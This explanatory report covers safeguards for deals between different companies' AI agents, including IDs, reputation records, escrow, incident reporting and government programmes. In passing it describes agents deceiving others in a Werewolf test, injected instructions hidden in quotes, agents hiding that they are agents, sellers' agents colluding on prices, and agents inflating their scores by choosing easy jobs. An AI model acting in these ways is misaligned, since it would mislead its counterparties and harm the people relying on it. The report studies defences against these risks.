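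The more serious objection is that a marketplace's operator gains power over everyone who trades there. It could raise fees or favour its own products, and a seller that left would lose its ratings, just as a restaurant cannot move its Yelp profile to Google. Members can limit this power by writing the rules themselves and appointing an outside arbitrator. A law could also require marketplaces to let sellers take their ratings with them. Chan and colleagues note that the EU's Digital Markets Act has encouraged large platforms to connect with rival services, but they leave open whether similar rules could work for agents.

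### Agent IDs and certificates

On the open internet, an agent must judge strangers largely by their messages, which current agents do poorly. Reid and colleagues cite WOLF, a test based on the game Werewolf, in which some players secretly deceive the rest. Agents playing the deceivers won 70 per cent of games, although the game is roughly balanced when competent people play. In another experiment, adding one persuasive adversary to a debate lowered a group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

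Chan and colleagues want to give agents evidence from outside the conversation. In one proposal, identity binding, a service confirms who a person or company is, then links that identity to an agent or its actions. A car's number plate works this way, since anyone can read it but only some people can look up the owner.

An agent ID would identify one running copy of an agent, with its own user, memory and tools, rather than the product, which thousands of companies may run. If the freight agent starts five helpers and each asks the seller for a different piece of information, the seller could tell from linked IDs that all five requests have the same source. The seller could also block one misbehaving copy without blocking the vendor's other customers.

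A certificate adds claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or whether a person reviews its actions. Its value depends on who checked those claims. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Dubious sites have more to gain from a certificate, so a careless certifier can attract the worst applicants. Certifiers of agents would therefore need supervision and would have to publish how they check claims.

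IDs also need an issuer. Reid and colleagues consider the technical standards mature but find no widely trusted organisation that issues credentials for agents. They point to Let's Encrypt, which made encrypted web connections nearly universal by issuing free certificates automatically. Its example suggests that agent credentials could be issued at low cost. But Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web domain, so a similar service for agents would prove no more than a signed agent card does. Checking that a company exists takes more work, and vendors have little reason to do it for agents that people run on their own computers.

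Registries would help agents find each other, but someone has to keep bad entries out. Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is building a registry with many operators, which would record each agent's accuracy, punctuality and incidents. Agents have already begun adding entries to public registries. In the AI Village, a long-running experiment by the organisation Sage, agents registered on several. According to Reid and colleagues, the share of MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6 per cent in early 2025 to 62 per cent a year later. A tool written by an agent is not necessarily harmful, but people cannot review entries as fast as agents add them. At a minimum, registries need signed entries and a quick way to withdraw bad ones.

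Identification can also harm people. Chan and colleagues warn that a leaked register could help attackers find valuable targets, and that less anonymity could deter whistleblowers. They suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold identities and reveal them only under set conditions, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. The intermediary might be hacked too, so it makes sense to require identification only when an agent commits to something. The buyer's agent could ask for prices anonymously but would have to identify its principal before placing a $20,000 order. Companies also have a weaker claim to anonymity than a person whose agent is asking about a medical problem.

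### Reputation and binding promises

An ID shows which company an agent works for, but not whether that company keeps its commitments. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a framework in which each customer signs a record of what an agent did, when, and to what specification. A buyer could then look for records of server deliveries instead of relying on an overall score, which an agent can inflate by accepting only easy jobs. Agents with little history would face low spending caps and close supervision, and would gain freedom as their record grew.

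Some records will be false. For example, a competitor could order from the seller and then report a failure that never happened. A reputation service can make this sabotage more expensive by accepting reports only from customers who paid for an order. Reid and colleagues describe a separate problem, that language models give praise more weight than criticism when they combine reports about other agents. The service can address this by publishing a count of documented failures instead of a model's summary.

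Where reputation is not enough, a binding promise can protect the parties. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the buyer put the payment into escrow, where neither side can take it, and that the seller add a bond. The deal counts as complete unless the buyer objects within an agreed period and deposits a matching bond. If software cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money.

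The bond has to outweigh what the seller could gain by cheating. Suppose the seller could ship eight servers and keep the payment for twelve, a gain *G* of about $6,500. If the panel catches this with probability *q*, and the seller then returns the overpayment and loses a bond *B*, cheating does not pay when

*qB* > (1 − *q*)*G*

If the panel catches 90 per cent of cheating, a bond of about $720 is enough. At 50 per cent, the bond must exceed $6,500, and at 25 per cent, $19,500. Good records therefore allow much smaller bonds. Large bonds would favour large companies, since a seller with 40 open orders and a $6,500 bond on each would have $260,000 tied up.

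A smart contract, a program on a shared ledger, could pay out automatically once its conditions are met. But Chan and colleagues note that such contracts work only with a reliable source of information about the physical world. The program cannot check a delivery itself, so a warehouse scanner or a person has to report how many servers arrived, and both companies have to trust that report.

Binding promises can also solve problems that no company could solve by its own restraint. In an assurance contract, each party's promise takes effect only if enough others join. The ten freight companies could each deposit $500 and promise to book one dock slot, on condition that all ten do the same. The dock would then load eight trucks instead of three. Sellers could also use assurance contracts to keep prices high. Although courts do not enforce price-fixing agreements, a program could enforce one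 by making payments automatically.

Tomašev and colleagues prefer decentralised markets to a central registry, which they doubt would scale. They also warn that a central coordinator can become a bottleneck and a single point of failure. Their alternative still relies on trusted parties, such as whoever issues the IDs, reports the delivery or sits on the panel, but companies could choose among several such parties and leave a bad one. The drawback is that no single operator would have the authority to stop everyone at once when a failure spreads.

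### Incident reports and monitoring across companies

A company that finds an injected instruction in a quote can warn its own partners, but other companies may receive the same quote. Chan and colleagues propose a shared system to which both agents and people could send reports. Agents' reports would be useful because, although a developer can monitor agents on its own servers, the agents and people dealing with an agent on a private computer may be the only ones to notice when it misbehaves.

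Such a reporting system would need a way to filter false reports, because an attacker could send thousands to distract investigators. It could require a verified identity and limit how many reports each company may file. Companies may also hesitate to report failures that damage their reputation. Aviation addresses this with confidential reporting, which lets the whole industry learn from one airline's mistake. But confidentiality makes it harder to hold anyone responsible, so Chan and colleagues expect accountability will still require some government involvement. In 2025 they found companies and charities running reporting systems for AI, but found no system that obliged a government or company to respond.

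Some failures produce no incident for any one company to report. Suppose a seller lists the same twelve servers on twenty marketplaces and sells them on every one. Each marketplace sees an ordinary order, and only their combined records show 240 servers sold from a stock of twelve. The marketplaces could detect this by comparing fingerprints of the serial numbers, without revealing their customers to each other. Reid and colleagues cite a similar 2025 trial by Swift, the payment messaging network, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data.

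Monitoring helps most when somebody can act on it. Automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in US share prices that temporarily erased about $1 trillion in value. Exchanges now use circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp fall. Nobody has an equivalent for agents that work across many platforms. According to Reid and colleagues, no standards body has brought the operators together to build one, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped other companies' business.

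An online service can prepare a smaller version by itself. Chan and colleagues suggest giving agents an interface separate from the website people use. If a malicious instruction starts spreading between agents, the service can shut down the agent interface and keep serving people. This works only if agents use that interface. Faster responses and higher usage limits would attract honest agents, but an agent that hides what it is could still use the website.

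### What governments could require

Voluntary arrangements do not cover companies that decline to join, and competition can discourage those that join. If a $5 check protects a $40 delivery, a carrier that skips it can charge an eighth less. Tomašev and colleagues therefore call for safety floors, which are mandatory checks for certain tasks, such as financial transactions or handling health data. They also suggest that before passing work on, an agent in a long chain should have to either accept responsibility for everything that follows or stop and ask its human principal for new authority.

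*A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) compares agents to ships, which broadcast their identity, position and course. It recommends registries of AI models, unique IDs and central incident reporting. The analogy supports common rules better than it supports tracking, because anyone can copy an agent in seconds, whereas a ship is large, expensive and registered by a country.

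Existing laws partly cover identifying agents and undoing their purchases. The EU AI Act requires AI systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI, a duty originally due to start on 2 August 2026. Because that duty protects people, it would not require the buyer's agent to identify itself to the seller's agent. US federal law lets consumers dispute fraudulent credit card charges, and so undo some of an agent's purchases, but it was not written for a company that wants to reverse an order for servers.

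Disclosure is hard to enforce, and Reid and colleagues warn that capable agents increasingly solve the puzzles meant to keep them off websites for people. But a law does not have to catch every agent. Banks already have to verify their customers, so a government could require payment providers to record which verified company authorised an agent to spend. An agent could still browse anonymously but could not easily take part in a large sale.

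Governments also have to decide when to act. Reid and colleagues argue that shared infrastructure costs less to build now and may be impossible to add once agents operate at scale. The internet is an example of the risk of waiting. Its networks find routes to each other through the Border Gateway Protocol, which lets any network announce a route to any other, even if it doesn't have one. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally took it down worldwide. Chan and colleagues report that network operators have been slow to adopt a version that can verify these announcements.

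This history supports both sides, because it shows how hard it is to add security later and how long a poor design can last once everyone depends on it. Since companies have deployed few agents that deal with other companies' agents, a detailed rule written now could easily address the wrong failure. It is better to start with rules that produce evidence and leave the technical design open, such as a duty to report serious incidents and to record who authorised a large purchase. Legislators could set a review date and add minimum controls once the reports show where harm occurs.

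### Where the main programmes stand

None of the main government programmes has yet produced binding rules for how one company's agent must deal with another's.

| Programme | What it is | Status | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Agent Standards Initiative | Work on standards, protocols and agent identity | Began in February 2026 and continues | None: its guidelines are voluntary |
| Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | Government guidance for companies that deploy agents | Published in January 2026 | None |
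| Australia's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* | A commissioned research report | Published in August 2026 | None |
| Scaling Trust, from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | Publicly funded research | Under way | None |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Commitments for developers of general models | Published in July 2025 | Voluntary, but linked to binding duties in the AI Act |

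In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which supports industry-led standards and open protocols and includes research on identity and security. NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on a concept paper about identity by 2 April. According to the software company WorkOS, the concept paper lists six existing standards that could cover most of what is needed, including OAuth and MCP but not A2A. It leaves open how to pass authority through several agents, as the server order requires when the freight agent brings in a haulier.

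By late October, NIST was still setting out principles. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second post in NIST's series on how agents prove who they are and what they may do. NIST also has a playbook for rogue agents. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the playbook for leaving victims exposed.

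Voluntary standards can still have practical force. The law firm Pillsbury advises companies to take part early, before the standards influence purchasing requirements and decisions by supervisors. If a government department buys only agents that follow a NIST guideline, vendors will probably build the same features for everyone, so it matters who writes the guideline. NIST's stated aims include "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", which may make other countries reluctant to adopt its choices.

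The framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority advises companies to limit an agent's access, keep people accountable for it and prepare its users. Reid and colleagues draw on it for two cross-company measures, which are mapping the data that leaves each company and labelling text with its origin. Their report for the Australian government identifies gaps that neither companies nor voluntary groups can close, but makes no policy recommendations. The government states that publishing the report does not commit the Commonwealth to any course of action.

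ARIA's programme addresses the shortage of evidence. Reid and colleagues cite it as an example of work on test environments where agents compete and cooperate, so that researchers can try out shared infrastructure before companies depend on it. Researchers could use such an environment to test whether escrow or reputation records still work when agents try to exploit them. The environment would also have to admit agents from independent companies.

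The EU code has more legal force but covers less of the problem. It applies to developers of general-purpose models, so it has no rules for how the buyer and the seller should settle a disputed order. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz welcome it as the first governance framework to acknowledge risks from interactions between agents, and expect European standards to replace it by 2027.

*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) found less direct duplication than expected between the work of the Internet Engineering Task Force and the World Wide Web Consortium, which maintains standards for the web. But vendors can still implement the same standard differently, and a dominant vendor may prefer an ID system that does not recognise its competitors' agents. Buyers can reduce this risk by insisting that they can export their agents' IDs and records, and that the standard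 includes a way to replace its security methods.

Companies with small budgets can adopt some safeguards without waiting for any of these programmes. Chan and colleagues observe that human review and a way to undo actions help even when nobody else adopts them, whereas an ID is useful only if others recognise it.

### The server order under two arrangements

Suppose the buyer, the seller and the freight company all belong to the marketplace described earlier, and the marketplace also requires the seller's inventory system to confirm every reservation. The seller's agent offers twelve servers for $19,400. The form requires a total, so the agent must add the $900 delivery charge. The buyer's purchasing system rejects $20,300 as over the limit, and the agents agree on $19,900. The marketplace then tries to reserve twelve servers through the inventory system, but only eight are left. The buyer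 learns this within minutes and can look for another seller before paying.

On an open network, the buyer's agent finds the seller through a registry, checks its ID and reads its delivery records. It places $19,400 in escrow, and the seller posts a bond. Nobody has defined "price", so the freight charge still takes the total above $20,000. The buyer discovers the shortage only when eight of the twelve servers arrive. It objects, and after the panel examines the warehouse's release note, the buyer gets about $6,500 back. It still has to rent cloud servers while it waits for the missing four.

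| Failure | Marketplace with entry rules | Open network with IDs, reputation records and escrow |
|---|---|---|
| The price leaves out delivery | The form prevents it | Nothing catches it unless the agents ask |
| The seller has too few servers | The reservation check prevents it | Escrow limits the loss after delivery |
| The manager lowers the spending limit during the negotiation | The buyer has 24 hours to cancel | Only the buyer's own check helps |
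| The seller takes the payment and disappears | The marketplace knows which company to pursue | Escrow protects the payment, but the seller may return under a new ID |
| A quote contains a hidden instruction | The marketplace can warn members and suspend the sender | Each company relies on its own defences and any shared reports |
| Sellers' agents keep prices high together | The marketplace can see the pattern, if it looks | Probably nobody sees enough prices |
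| The buyer's agent reveals its spending limit | Nothing catches it | Nothing catches it |

Neither arrangement can protect the spending limit, because neither operator knows it is secret. The buyer has to keep the limit away from the agent's model.

The marketplace catches more of these failures, and earlier, but it covers only its members and charges for the service. The open network gives the buyer more sellers. The buyer could use both, letting its agent collect quotes from anyone but requiring it to place any order above, say, $1,000 through a marketplace with a cancellation period.
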